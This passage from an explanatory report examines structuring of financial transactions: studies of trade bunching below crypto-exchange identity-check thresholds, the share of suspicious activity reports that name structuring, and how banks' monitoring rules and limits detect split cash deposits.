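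The size of the effect depended on the method and sample. When the range below the threshold was narrowed from 100 units to 70, the estimate for Bitcoin trades in euros fell to 0.5 (standard error 0.6) and was no longer distinguishable from zero. An earlier draft, *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice* (Nershi 2020), used the first 34 days of data and reported estimates of 5.8 for Bitcoin in dollars, 5.3 for Bitcoin in euros and about 18 for both Bitcoin and Ethereum in yen. The published article found no significant bunching for Ethereum in yen, although the two sets of estimates are not directly comparable because the draft pooled exchanges with different rules and calculated the surplus somewhat differently.

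### Comparison exchanges and false thresholds

Nershi repeated the test where no rule applied, at 500 and 1,500 dollars or euros and the corresponding amounts in yen. The table shows where the published article reports significant bunching.

| Exchanges | Below 1,000 | Below 500 | Below 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check from the threshold upward | Yes, except Ethereum in yen | Only Ethereum in yen | Only Ethereum in yen |
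| No rule | No | Yes, in dollars | No |
| Check every customer | No | Yes, for Bitcoin | No |

The first column shows the pattern we would expect if customers were avoiding the identity check. On exchanges that checked everyone, Ethereum trades just below $1,000 were less common than predicted, because many customers traded exactly $1,000 instead. This common preference for round numbers makes a surplus just below the threshold harder to find.

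The clusters below $500 are harder to explain. Nershi attributes them to the larger number of small trades on these exchanges, but the fitted curve should already account for that. Either the curve fit the data poorly or something other than a rule made people trade just under $500. Either problem could also arise at $1,000.

A result that is not significant may not rule out a large cluster. For Bitcoin trades on Binance US, which had to check every customer, Nershi estimated bunching of 0.04 with a standard error of 1.96. That estimate is compatible with a true value of 3, which is as large as most of the clusters attributed to avoidance. Nershi's draft used Gemini as its example of clustering, with an estimate of 6.4 and a standard error of 2.0. Gemini is a New York exchange, so it should have been checking every customer too.

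The evidence for yen is especially weak, although the estimate for Bitcoin in yen was the largest. With a 70-unit range, that estimate was 6.7 at the real threshold and 5.3 and 14.6 at the two false ones. The estimates at the false thresholds were statistically insignificant only because their standard errors were large. Yen also had no comparison group, since the exchanges with no rule or with universal checks were measured in dollars or euros.

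Round quantities of cryptocurrency may partly explain the bunching, since many people trade amounts such as 0.1 Bitcoin regardless of their value. Bitcoin traded at a little over $9,000 for much of July 2020, so 0.1 Bitcoin was worth a little over $900 and nearly 100,000 yen, just below both thresholds. Nershi argues that prices varied too much across exchanges and over time for this to account for the results, and that two cryptocurrencies showed the same pattern. Exchanges that checked everyone had almost the same prices, which makes the comparison in dollars more convincing than the result in yen.

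The draft reports that Extstock, a British exchange, applied its threshold in euros whatever currency the customer used. Its Ethereum trades for euros clustered just below €1,000, and its trades for dollars clustered around $1,115, also just below €1,000 at the average exchange rate. Trades of Ethereum for Bitcoin did not require a check and had no such cluster. Round quantities alone do not easily explain this pattern, because customers who liked round dollar amounts would have had no reason to choose $1,115.

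Ethereum trades for dollars and euros gave the clearest results. With the 70-unit range, the estimates were 2.4 and 1.1 at the real thresholds, or about 35 and 16 percent more trades than predicted, and no more than about 0.4 at the false ones. Some customers probably kept their trades below the threshold, but the surplus was modest compared with the number of ordinary trades of the same size.

### Before and after a new rule in the British Virgin Islands

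Nershi ran a second test using a rule change that occurred during the study. On July 10, 2020, the British Virgin Islands told cryptocurrency businesses to check customers making transactions of $1,000 or more. Nershi compared two exchanges there with exchanges that had no rule, before and after that date. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change on the unregulated exchanges from the change on the regulated ones, to remove trends that affected the whole market.

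The outcome was each $10 bin's share of the day's trades within $250 of the threshold, which averages 2 percent. For Bitcoin, the share of the bin from $990 to $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points more than on the unregulated exchanges. Across the five bins from $950 to $1,000, the average rise was 1.8 points per bin. The corresponding figures for Ethereum were 3.4 and 1.1 points. Shares just below $500 and $1,500 did not change significantly.

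Most of the increase was in the last $10 below the threshold, which accounted for 7.6 of the about 9 points gained across the five Bitcoin bins. Nershi suggested in the draft that a savvy customer who wanted to avoid the check without attracting attention would choose about $950, since $999 looks like avoidance.

Other estimates for the same exchanges make the rule's effect less clear. Measured over the full $100 below the threshold, bunching in Bitcoin was already 3.7 bins before the rule and 3.1 afterwards. For Ethereum it fell from 3.5 to 2.7, though there were few trades before the rule. Nershi suggests that Bitcoin customers may have anticipated the change. Trades in round quantities could also explain the earlier Bitcoin bunching, because 0.1 Bitcoin was worth between $900 and $950 in early July. A cluster at that amount would count in the full $100 range, but not in the five bins nearest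 the threshold.

The test also had only nine days of data from before the change, because collection began on July 1. That is too few to show whether the two groups of exchanges had been following the same trend. Nershi did not know when the two exchanges began checking customers and says that the results are not definitive. Judging by the number of observations, the tests at the false thresholds covered only eight trading pairs for Bitcoin and five for Ethereum. With so few pairs, the usual standard errors tend to be too small.

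Nershi expects thresholds in banking to produce similar clusters. This is plausible, but the size of the effect on exchanges is a poor guide to its size in cash deposits. An exchange customer who passes one identity check no longer needs to stay below the threshold, while a bank customer faces a new report every time their cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Bank customers therefore have a stronger reason to keep avoiding the threshold. But the effect could also be weaker at banks, because they already know who their customers are, and splitting cash to avoid a report is a crime that they look for.

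### One order can become several trades

A recorded trade may be only part of what a customer decided to buy or sell, because an exchange matches each order with orders from other customers and may fill it in several parts. Someone who sells $2,500 of Bitcoin might be matched with buyers who want $950, $900 and $650. The public record could then contain three trades below $1,000 that came from a single $2,500 order.

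The records contain no names or account numbers, so Nershi could not reassemble orders that were split during matching or convert the surplus of trades into a number of customers. This splitting probably does not explain the clusters, because matching orders of many different sizes should scatter the parts over a wide range. It is more likely to blur a real cluster by adding small trades whose size nobody chose.

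Some recorded trades may be fake, because exchanges sometimes invent trades to appear busier. Nershi cites an estimate that up to 95 percent of the transactions reported to websites that compile exchange data are fake. Collecting trades directly from the exchanges reduces this problem, but an exchange can put fake trades in its own feed. The draft had used Coinsbit as its example of an exchange without bunching, but Coinsbit was later left out because its trades looked fake. Fake trades would dilute any bunching, so if they were more common on unregulated exchanges, those exchanges would appear to have less bunching than their customers produced.

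### Splitting a sum or making one smaller transaction

A customer with $1,800 to trade can avoid the identity check by making two trades of $900. Another might trade only $950. Both add to the cluster below $1,000, but only the first exchanges the full amount without a check. In the draft, Nershi assumed that customers would make more and smaller trades to exchange the same total. The data cannot confirm this without a way to link trades by the same person.

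In principle, counting trades above and below the threshold could distinguish customers who make a smaller trade from those who split a large one. If 100 customers each replace one large trade with one smaller trade, 100 trades disappear above the threshold and 100 appear below it. If they split each trade in two, 100 disappear and 200 appear. The surplus below the threshold divided by the shortfall above it therefore gives the average number of pieces per trade, provided that the analyst can measure both completely.

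Nershi's test at the $1,000 threshold does not allow this calculation because it counted trades only up to $1,250. Splitting a trade into two of $900 to $1,000 each requires an original trade of $1,800 to $2,000, which is well outside that range. Even with a wider range, the shortfall would be spread thinly over many amounts, and a small error in the predicted curve could change the answer from one piece to two.

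The published estimates also assume that the threshold does not affect the number of trades just above it. If customers reduce $1,050 trades to $990, the counts above the threshold fall, and the curve fitted to those counts predicts too few trades below it. The estimated surplus is then too high. The heap of trades at exactly $1,000 has the opposite effect, and it is not clear which effect is larger.

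The motive is also uncertain. The draft acknowledged that people who have committed no crime may avoid an identity check for privacy. Nershi argued that most people would accept a quick, one-time check unless they had something to hide, but the study had no data on where the money came from.

A bank can more easily tell splitting from a smaller transaction because its records identify the account and often the person at the counter. If a customer deposits $9,500 on Monday and $8,500 on Wednesday, the bank can ask whether both came from the same $18,000. If no second deposit follows, the bank's records won't show whether the customer spent the remaining cash, kept it at home or took it to another bank.

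## How many suspicious activity reports are about structuring?

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, and 1.25 million of them (about 26 percent) listed structuring, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. There was one such report for every 17 currency reports filed that year.

Structuring ranked fourth among the broad categories of suspicious activity that FinCEN lists, behind "other suspicious activity" (3.2 million), money laundering (2 million) and fraud (1.8 million).

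### Shares of reports and shares of boxes

Each broad category on the suspicious activity report form contains several boxes, about seventy in all when FinCEN introduced the current design. Under the instructions quoted in FinCEN's *SAR Stats* (2014), filers should check every box that applies. In their conference paper *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash*, Moyara Ruehsen and Phil Murphy list six boxes for structuring. One is for transactions below the currency report threshold and another for transactions below the threshold for some other BSA record. The rest cover customers who change or cancel a transaction to avoid either requirement, customers who ask suspicious questions about the rules, and other structuring.

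A bank that reports a run of $9,500 deposits for structuring may also doubt where the cash came from and see no business reason for the deposits. It would then check three boxes on one report. The categories in FinCEN's review therefore add up to more than 8.3 million entries on 4.8 million reports. Structuring appears on 26 percent of the reports but makes up about 15 percent of the entries.

*Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, ranks the individual boxes that banks checked in calendar 2025. Suspicion about the source of funds came first at 9.08 percent, and transactions with no apparent lawful purpose came second at 9.04 percent. Transactions below the currency report threshold were third at 8.65 percent, ahead of suspicious wire transfers (8.15 percent) and check fraud (7.46 percent).

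These percentages appear to be shares of all checked boxes. Banks filed 2.193 million reports in 2025, so if 7.46 percent of them had named check fraud, the total would be about 164,000. But OrboGraph's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) Trends for Depository Institutions* (2026), a software vendor's tally of FinCEN's figures, lists 401,064 for check fraud with personal or business checks alone. That is 7.46 percent of about 5.4 million boxes, or roughly two and a half boxes per report.

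On the same basis, banks checked the box for transactions below the currency threshold about 465,000 times, on about 21 percent of their reports. Adding check fraud with cashier's checks and other instruments raises the estimate to 24 percent, though this may count some reports twice. Both estimates are far above 8.65 percent.

The ranking also depends on how finely the form divides each subject. The form splits fraud into separate boxes, such as checks, wire transfers and credit cards, so check fraud ranked below the main structuring box in 2025 even though fraud as a whole was more common than structuring. Check fraud was the box banks marked most often in each year from 2022 to 2024.

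### Money services businesses

Forvis Mazars ranked the boxes only for banks, but a rough estimate is possible for money services businesses, which also include money transmitters and cryptocurrency exchanges. Ruehsen and Murphy found that these businesses filed more structuring reports than banks did over the ten years they studied, and projected about 600,000 such reports for 2023. FinCEN counted 1.26 million reports of all kinds from money services businesses in fiscal 2025. If the number of structuring reports stayed near 600,000, nearly half of the reports these businesses filed that year named structuring.

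This estimate fits the figures for banks. Subtracting 600,000 from the 1.25 million structuring reports leaves 650,000 from all other filers. If all of those came from banks, they would be 23 percent of the 2.8 million reports that banks filed in the same fiscal year.

The box for the currency report threshold probably ranks lower at money services businesses than structuring as a whole. Many of their customers send a few thousand dollars at a time, so they often have reason to avoid the $3,000 threshold for transfer records instead, which has its own box.

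### Why one total is 4.7 million and another 4.1 million

ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives a total of 4.7 million reports for fiscal 2024, while Forvis Mazars gives 4.105 million for calendar 2025. The second total is 13 percent lower, but filings rose in both series. FinCEN's total grew to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, and Forvis Mazars reported an increase of 8 percent over calendar 2024, which implies about 3.8 million reports that year.

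The different calendars cannot explain the gap of about 700,000 reports. Fiscal 2025 and calendar 2025 share nine months, so institutions would have had to file about 700,000 fewer reports in the last quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2024. They filed about 950,000 in an average quarter of 2024, so this would be a drop of roughly three-quarters at the end of a record year.

The two totals must therefore include different sets of reports. Most of the 2025 gap is in the figures for banks, which are 2.8 million in FinCEN's review and 2.193 million in the Forvis Mazars summary. Neither publication gives a reason. Perhaps only the larger count includes corrections and follow-up reports on customers whose suspicious activity continued. A share calculated from both series would be wrong. For example, dividing FinCEN's 1.25 million structuring reports by the smaller total, 4.1 million,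 would give 30 percent instead of 26.

### The share since 1996

The series begins in April 1996, when a single suspicious activity report replaced banks' criminal referral forms and the option to mark a currency report as suspicious. FinCEN's *1st Review of the Suspicious Activity Reporting System (SARS)* (1998) covers the first 18 months, in which institutions filed 109,887 reports listing 117,532 possible violations. The largest category, with 46,738 entries, combined money laundering with violations of the BSA, including structuring.

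| Period | Filers | What the figure covers | Share of entries | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996–September 1997 | Banks | BSA violations and money laundering | 40% | 43% |
| Calendar 2025 | Banks | Transactions below the currency report threshold | 8.65% | 21–24% (estimate) |
| Fiscal 2025 | All institutions | Any structuring | About 15% | 26% |

Much of the fall in structuring's share of banks' reports, from 40 percent in the 1990s to 8.65 percent in 2025, comes from the way the form works. Only about 9 percent of the early reports named more than one violation, so shares of entries and shares of reports were nearly the same. Banks now check two or three boxes on a typical report, which reduces each box's share of all entries.

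The early category was also much broader than structuring. FinCEN's analysts read most of the reports in it and judged that about half described simple, one-time attempts to avoid a currency report or another BSA requirement. About 4,200 others involved organized movements of money through particular accounts, and about 4,000 concerned something other than cash deposits and withdrawals. The remaining reports, roughly 15,000, described what FinCEN called "sloppy money laundering," in which people repeatedly split deposits or had several others deposit cash into one account.

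If all the simple attempts and sloppy laundering counted as structuring, it would have appeared on about 35 percent of reports in the 1990s. The true figure was probably somewhat lower. Structuring has therefore probably fallen as a share of banks' reports, even though the number of structuring reports has grown from at most 26,000 a year to more than 400,000. Reports of fraud grew faster, especially from about 2018.

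Several changes make it impossible to construct a continuous series across the two periods. Money services businesses had to start reporting on their own form in October 2002. They filed 357,110 reports by the end of June 2004, but 30 percent did not identify the type of activity, according to FinCEN's *The SAR Activity Review* (2004). The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, noted that the combined category was still the most common for banks at the end of 2005.

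The largest break in the data came with the current form, which institutions could use from March 2012 and had to use from April 2013. The old forms had general boxes such as "BSA/Structuring/Money Laundering," while the new one separated structuring from money laundering and added about forty options. FinCEN called the new data a baseline and declined to compare them with earlier years. Some banks kept typing the old combined label into the new form's "other" fields under both structuring and money laundering. According to Bankers Compliance's *FinCEN Updates SAR Form*, a later update added or modified structuring options, so there may be a smaller break within the current series.

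### When the pandemic closed cash businesses

Ruehsen and Murphy use the newer part of the series to argue that criminals had begun to structure more of their cash. A criminal who controls a restaurant can add illegal cash to its daily takings and deposit the total as ordinary revenue. This became much harder when the Covid-19 pandemic closed restaurants and concert venues in spring 2020.

Ruehsen and Murphy collected monthly counts of structuring reports from FinCEN's public database for 2014 to 2023, with the last year incomplete, and looked for a lasting change in the average. Their test adds up how far each month has been from the average of the whole series:

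Sₖ = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (xₖ − x̄)

Here xₖ is the number of reports in month k and x̄ is the overall average. If the average never changes, the sum stays fairly close to zero. If the average rises partway through, the sum falls during the early months, when counts are below x̄, and climbs back during the later months. The sum's lowest point gives the likely date of the change.

The test dated the change to June 2020 for money services businesses and August 2020 for banks, although the number of reports from banks had first jumped in April. Ruehsen and Murphy then fitted a second model that allowed for several changes and found that a single change fit each series best. Banks filed 53 percent more structuring reports a year in 2021–2023 than in 2014–2019. Reports from money services businesses peaked in 2021, then fell back to their 2020 level.

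Something clearly changed in 2020, but the study cannot show that displaced criminals were the cause. The timing of the first jump fits that explanation poorly. A bank has up to 30 days to file after it detects suspicious activity, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. Ruehsen and Murphy treat casinos' reports from April to June as reflecting activity from March to May. By the same reasoning, banks' April reports were mostly about deposits in March, when many businesses had only just closed or were still open.

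Honest businesses could also have produced some of the increase. A restaurant that used to deposit $15,000 at a time might have deposited $8,000 once it could sell only takeout. The restaurant would look to its bank like a customer that had suddenly begun keeping its deposits below the threshold.

Banks may also have been filing more reports of all kinds. Ruehsen and Murphy think better detection alone is unlikely to explain a 53 percent increase, but they did not test this. All institutions together filed 1.64 million reports in 2013 and about 3.8 million in 2024, an increase of more than 130 percent. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that structuring may have become a smaller share of reports even as the number of structuring reports rose.

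Comparing states would be a stronger test. If the explanation is right, structuring reports should have risen more where restaurants and bars stayed closed longer. FinCEN publishes counts by state, though some banks file from a central office far from the branch where the customer made the deposit.

### Filing habits and customers' conduct

Central filing probably explains some odd results in the national figures. North Carolina and Ohio ranked second and third among the states in 2025, ahead of New York and Texas. The Charlotte metropolitan area, where Bank of America has its headquarters, ranked second behind New York's, though it is unlikely to have more suspicious activity than Los Angeles, which ranked fifth.

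A few institutions also have a large influence on the total. The ten largest filers accounted for about 45 percent of all reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). That is an average of about 210,000 each. If one of them had a typical mix of reports and reported twice as many cases of structuring, the national count of structuring reports would rise by about 55,000, or more than 4 percent, without any change in what customers did.

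The number of suspicious activity reports depends heavily on how banks have to file them. In 1995, the last full year of the old system, banks marked about 150,000 currency reports as suspicious, which took only a check mark. The new system, introduced in 1996, required them to describe what had happened, and they filed about 31,000 reports a year on money laundering and BSA violations. Customers are unlikely to have changed their behavior so quickly. FinCEN thought bankers were paying closer attention to the facts before deciding that something was suspicious. One new report could also cover a series of transactions.

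For the same reason, the number of reports doesn't reliably indicate the number of customers or the amount of money. One early report described 94 cash deposits, totaling $637,000, by a single customer over two years. A customer can also be the subject of several reports, because banks file again if the activity continues. The amounts can differ greatly between types of institution. Among the reports on suspected human smuggling that FinCEN analyzed from 2023 to 2025, money services businesses filed about 97 percent, but the 3 percent filed by banks accounted for about 61 percent of the money (FinCEN's *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling*).

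Structuring also ranks high partly because banks find it easy to notice. In the 1990s, most reports about cash began with a conversation at the counter. About 21,000 of the early reports concerned customers who tried to change the amount of a transaction after learning it required a report or record. In one case, a woman with money from a $17 million theft from an armored-car company asked a teller how much she could deposit before the bank had to file a form, and added that the money was not from drugs.

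Banks now also use software that searches for repeated deposits below the threshold. Ruehsen and Murphy write that structuring is so easy to find and report that compliance staff consider the paperwork something of a nuisance. Illegal cash mixed into a restaurant's takings is much harder to detect, so it produces fewer reports for each dollar laundered.

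## What rules do banks use to find split deposits?

Banks look for split deposits in their ordinary account records. When a customer deposits cash, the teller enters the amount and the account number, and the bank's central system posts the deposit. A monitoring program later copies the deposit from that system, groups it with the customer's other recent transactions and checks them against detection rules. If the transactions meet a rule's conditions, the program raises an alert, and an employee looks for an explanation.

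Banks keep their rules secret, as Spar Nord did with its thresholds. The public sources are the federal examination manual and the documentation of companies that sell monitoring software. They describe the kinds of rules a bank can use, but not the figures any bank has chosen.

### From the counter to an alert

Banks start with same-day totals because the law requires them. Software usually adds up each customer's cash, but staff can override it, for instance if it has combined two people with the same name. A mistaken override could cause the bank to miss a required report. The FFIEC therefore suggests that the bank's BSA compliance officer or another senior manager approve overrides, and that the bank review them afterwards.

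Other rules cover longer periods and search for cash that never led to a currency report. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, another chapter of the examination manual, describes two methods. In the simpler one, an employee reads regular lists of transactions, such as all the past month's cash deposits above a certain amount. Banks that are large, operate in many places or have many higher-risk customers typically use automated systems, which can apply several overlapping rules to each account. They might apply one rule to all personal customers and a more refined one to those whose wages arrive by direct deposit.

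A teller can also trigger an alert by reporting a customer who asks how to avoid the paperwork. A bank that receives a grand jury subpoena about a customer should review that customer's account, although the subpoena alone does not require the bank to file a suspicious activity report.

### The manual's filters

The FFIEC gives four examples of filters for lists of cash transactions. Two of them search for transactions below the $10,000 reporting threshold. One selects single or multiple transactions in a range such as $7,000 to $10,000. The other selects smaller transactions that add up to a large sum over a period, such as $3,000 transactions that total $30,000 over 15 days. The remaining two cover multiple transactions above $10,000 and totals for each customer.

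These figures are only examples, and each bank's management chooses its own. The FFIEC gives no minimum number of transactions or time period for the band between $7,000 and $10,000. As written, the filter would list every cash transaction in that range, including a single $8,000 withdrawal to buy a used car. An employee reading the list can skip such a transaction, but an automated system would raise an alert for each one unless the bank set a minimum number and a period.

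The table shows the currency report and the two filters as conditions. The entries in italics are assumptions added to complete the filters and don't come from the manual.

| Rule | Each deposit | Count | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency report | Any amount | Any | One business day | More than $10,000 |
| Band filter | $7,000 to $10,000 | *3 or more* | *15 days* | *No minimum* |
| Small-deposit filter | $3,000 *to $10,000* | *2 or more* | 15 days | $30,000 *or more* |

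The manual does not specify whether $3,000 is a minimum or a typical size. The table uses it as a minimum, so the small-deposit filter also counts deposits large enough for the band filter. A bank could instead limit the small-deposit filter to deposits of around $3,000, so that the two filters cover separate ranges.

### Four customers

Suppose four customers of one bank make only the following cash deposits. The first two never make more than one deposit in a business day.

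| Customer | Total | Currency report | Band filter | Small-deposit filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four deposits of $9,200 in ten days | $36,800 | No | Alert at the third deposit | Alert at the fourth |
| Ten deposits of $3,400 in fifteen days | $34,000 | No | No alert | Alert at the ninth |
| A shop depositing $8,500 every business day | $93,500 in fifteen days | No | Alert at the third deposit | Alert at the fourth |
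| Two deposits of $6,000 at two branches on one day | $12,000 | Yes | No alert | No alert |

The customer with the $9,200 deposits meets the band filter on the third deposit, when the total is $27,600. The fourth deposit takes the total past $30,000, and the customer then meets the small-deposit filter as well.

The $3,400 deposits are far outside the band filter's range, so it never flags them, however many the customer makes. The small-deposit filter raises an alert at the ninth deposit, when the total reaches $30,600.

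The shop meets both filters within its first week and keeps meeting them as long as it stays in business. Its fifteen-day total assumes eleven business days in that period.

The bank files a currency report for $12,000 covering the two $6,000 deposits. Each deposit is too small for the band filter, and their total is well below $30,000. Unless something else about the customer seemed suspicious, the bank would not need to do anything else.

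Both filters treat the shop and the customer with four $9,200 deposits the same way. The shop is the more extreme case, with nearly three times as many deposits and two and a half times as much money. An honest shop can easily make more near-threshold deposits than someone splitting a single large sum.

FFIEC also gives an example of a badly designed rule, a structuring filter that responds only when a customer's cash exceeds $10,000 in a day. Of these four customers, the filter would flag only the one with two $6,000 deposits, whom the bank already has to report. FFIEC recommends that banks check for gaps like this before they put a rule into use.

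### Rules in commercial software

Software companies offer similar rules with more settings. Oracle's *Supported Scenarios (System Recommended Thresholds)* lists the detection rules in one of the company's compliance products. One rule counts transactions just below a reporting threshold over a period the bank chooses. It covers cash, wire transfers and instruments such as money orders, and can apply several thresholds at once. WorkFusion, another software company, lists separate rules for repeated deposits and repeated withdrawals just below a threshold.

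A second Oracle rule adds up smaller cash deposits or withdrawals, typically over two weeks or 30 days, including those at different branches. It works much like the manual's small-deposit filter.

A third rule totals a customer's cash over the current day and the day before, and raises an alert if the sum is above the currency report threshold. Because it covers two days, this rule can flag transactions that need no currency report, such as deposits of $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday. It would also flag the shop almost every day, because two of its deposits come to $17,000.

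Another rule ignores the reporting threshold and looks for deposits of the same or similar amounts. Oracle reasons that most deposits have a specific purpose, so their amounts should vary. The first three customers could all meet this rule, depending on the minimum number of deposits and the minimum total the bank set.

Many deposits and a large total are poor signs of structuring on their own. Splunk, which makes software for searching data, publishes an example rule that flags an account with more than 10 transactions, a total above 100,000 and an average of fewer than five transactions an hour. The shop is the only one of the four customers that would meet this rule, on its twelfth day of deposits. Splunk wrote the rule as an illustration for its users, and it is not evidence that any bank uses these figures.

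Banks can also look for structuring in the cashier's checks, money orders and traveler's checks that they sell for cash. They must keep records of sales between $3,000 and $10,000. The FFIEC suggests reviewing these records over 30, 60 or 90 days for frequent buyers, common payees and consecutive serial numbers. A longer period helps because someone might buy only one or two checks a week.

### Linking accounts within a bank

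A rule that examines one account at a time can miss a series of deposits spread over several. Suppose the customer with four $9,200 deposits put two into a checking account and two into a savings account. Neither account would have the three deposits needed to trigger the band filter. For this reason, one of FFIEC's example filters totals cash by customer name, tax identification number or the bank's own customer file number.

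Each way of grouping accounts can go wrong. Matching by name can miss accounts when a customer's name is spelled differently, and can combine the accounts of two customers who share a name. Matching by tax number is more reliable for one person's accounts, but it does not connect those of a married couple or of a company and its owner.

Oracle allows some of its rules to run on whole households, using the bank's own method of grouping customers. A shared address is an obvious basis, but it can group unconnected people. If three tenants of one building each deposited $9,000 in the same fortnight, a rule that treated them as a household would count three near-threshold deposits together.

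Companies with the same owner usually have separate tax numbers, but banks have to identify the owners of many corporate customers, and this information can show that one person is behind several accounts. If it helps a bank determine that transactions had no apparent purpose other than avoiding a currency report, the FFIEC expects the bank to consider filing a suspicious activity report. A bank may have good reason to link companies more freely for monitoring than for currency reports, because a mistaken link in a detection rule only leads to an alert that takes time to review, while wrongly combining two companies' cash could lead to an unnecessary currency report.

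The bank can also link accounts through the person who brings in the cash. If tellers record that person's identity, a rule can count all the deposits one courier makes, whoever owns the accounts. But GAO found that some large banks did not collect this information for transactions below $10,000, so such a rule would have little data to use at those banks. None of these links extends to accounts at other banks.

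### Comparing customers with their past and with similar businesses

Banks can often use an account's history to distinguish a shop's daily takings from a sudden series of deposits by someone who rarely uses cash, which they can't do with fixed amounts alone. One of Oracle's rules compares an account's recent activity with its average over previous months. The shop deposits $178,500 in a month with 21 business days, and the rule raises no alert if it deposited about the same last month. If the customer who made four $9,200 deposits normally deposits $500 in cash a month, the $36,800 total is more than 70 times the usual amount.

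Oracle offers a separate rule for accounts whose activity varies widely. It compares recent activity with the highest previous month instead of the average. A souvenir shop whose cash deposits triple every July would exceed its average every year, but would exceed its previous peak only in an unusually good summer.

New customers have no history, so banks can use what they learned when the account opened. One Oracle rule compares transactions with the activity the bank expected, and another compares incoming money with the customer's stated income. If the customer who made ten deposits of $3,400 had reported earning $4,000 a month, the deposits would equal eight and a half months' income.

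Roberts-Howard (2024), in *Structuring deposits*, warns that a customer whose deposits look the same as always may have been structuring all along. Roberts-Howard investigates financial crime for Abrigo, a company that sells monitoring software to American banks. A rule based only on an account's past would miss a customer who has split deposits since opening the account.

Comparing a customer with similar businesses can reveal activity that is consistent from month to month but wrong for the type of business. The FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing business that regularly deposits large amounts of cash, when it should be withdrawing large amounts to pay its customers. Likewise, if a shop deposits $178,500 a month and similar shops nearby deposit $60,000, the bank has reason to ask where the extra cash comes from.

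Some automated systems use both comparisons and adjust as they collect more data. The FFIEC calls these intelligent systems, to distinguish them from systems with fixed rules. Their results still depend on choosing a group of similar customers. A convenience store that sells lottery tickets and cashes checks could look unusual when compared with clothing shops.

### How banks set the limits

A rule's limits determine which customers it flags and how many alerts the bank's staff have to review. Raising the bottom of the band filter from $7,000 to $9,000 would remove the shop and keep the customer with four $9,200 deposits. Raising the required count from three to five would also reduce the number of alerts, but it would remove that customer and keep the shop, whose deposits have the more ordinary explanation.

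Banks can reduce this problem by dividing customers into segments and setting different limits for each. Five near-threshold deposits in two weeks may be routine for a grocery store but very unusual for a salaried employee. The Central Bank of the UAE recommends that the institutions it supervises segment customers in this way. It also suggests that institutions with more transactions consider using statistical tests to see what happens when they raise or lower the limits.

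Oracle's guide to a program that recommends limits shows how a bank might calculate them. For each segment, the program takes monthly totals from a sample of 1 percent of customers or 25,000 customers, whichever is larger. It removes extreme values and scales the totals to the period the rule covers. It then fits a statistical model to these figures and uses the model to simulate the whole segment.

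Oracle assumes by default that any value below the 85th percentile is acceptable. For a normal distribution, this is about one standard deviation above the average. The program then chooses lower limits for riskier customers:

| Customer's risk | Range for the limit | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|
| High | 85th to 90th percentile | 85th percentile |
| Medium | 90th to 95th percentile | 90th percentile |
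| Regular | 95th to 99.9th percentile | 95th percentile |

Within each range, the program compares values a tenth of a percentile apart and places the limit just before the largest jump. Suppose the 93rd percentile of fifteen-day cash totals is $40,000, and the next two values are $40,400 and $46,000. The first increase is 1 percent and the second is about 14 percent. If no other increase in the range is larger, the limit for medium-risk customers would be $40,400. Oracle reasons that a large jump marks a change in behavior.

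The effect on workload is easy to calculate with the simpler alternative. Suppose a segment has 10,000 small shops, of which 500 are high risk, 1,500 medium risk and 8,000 regular, and all three groups deposit similar amounts. The limits would flag 15 percent of the high-risk shops, 10 percent of the medium-risk shops and 5 percent of the regular shops, for a total of 625 every two weeks. If one reviewer can handle ten alerts a day, the bank needs about seven reviewers for this one rule. Using the 85th percentile for every shop would produce 1,500 alerts and require 15 reviewers.

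Because these limits are based on percentiles, they flag about the same number of shops regardless of how many are structuring. A high percentile means that a customer's total is high compared with others in the segment, which is a reason to look more closely but is weak evidence of the customer's purpose. Oracle acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for setting limits, and a bank can change the percentiles to suit its tolerance for risk.

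The same program can test new limits before the bank adopts them. It simulates a customer trying to move money through the bank and measures how well the rules detect the activity. Oracle considers a change successful if it improves detection without disproportionately increasing alerts.

Regulators accept that banks must choose where to concentrate their staff, but they have punished a bank for letting staffing determine how many alerts it examined. FinCEN (2018) found that U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring system generated for investigation between 2011 and 2014, and devoted too few resources to the work. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty, which also covered other violations, including inadequate currency reporting. Unlike an ordinary limit, a cap of this kind might mean that deposits reviewed in a quiet month would go unreviewed in a busy one.

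The program rules that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would keep this distinction. Banks would direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. But if a bank consistently failed to carry out controls because it lacked resources, that would count as a material failure, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

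### From an alert to a report

According to FFIEC, the 30-day period for filing a suspicious activity report begins when the bank has appropriately reviewed the activity and determined that it is suspicious, not when the software raises an alert. An inheritance or the sale of a house can also cause an alert, and the bank needs time to rule out such explanations. FFIEC sets no fixed deadline for the review but requires the bank to finish it within a reasonable time.

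The reviewer examines the rest of the account and what the bank knows about the customer. Roberts-Howard describes a convenience store that deposits its takings every day, sometimes in amounts close to the reporting threshold. Its largest deposits arrive on Mondays, after the weekend's business. The store also receives card payments into the account and pays suppliers and the tax authorities from it. Without other warning signs, Roberts-Howard would generally regard these deposits as reasonable.

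The invented shop would be harder to clear if it deposited exactly $8,500 every day. Sales vary, so the shop must be holding back cash on good days or adding cash on bad ones. It may have a simple reason, such as keeping a reserve for change and supplies, but the reviewer would need to ask. If the deposits varied between $7,800 and $9,300 and followed the shop's card sales, they would look much more like ordinary takings.

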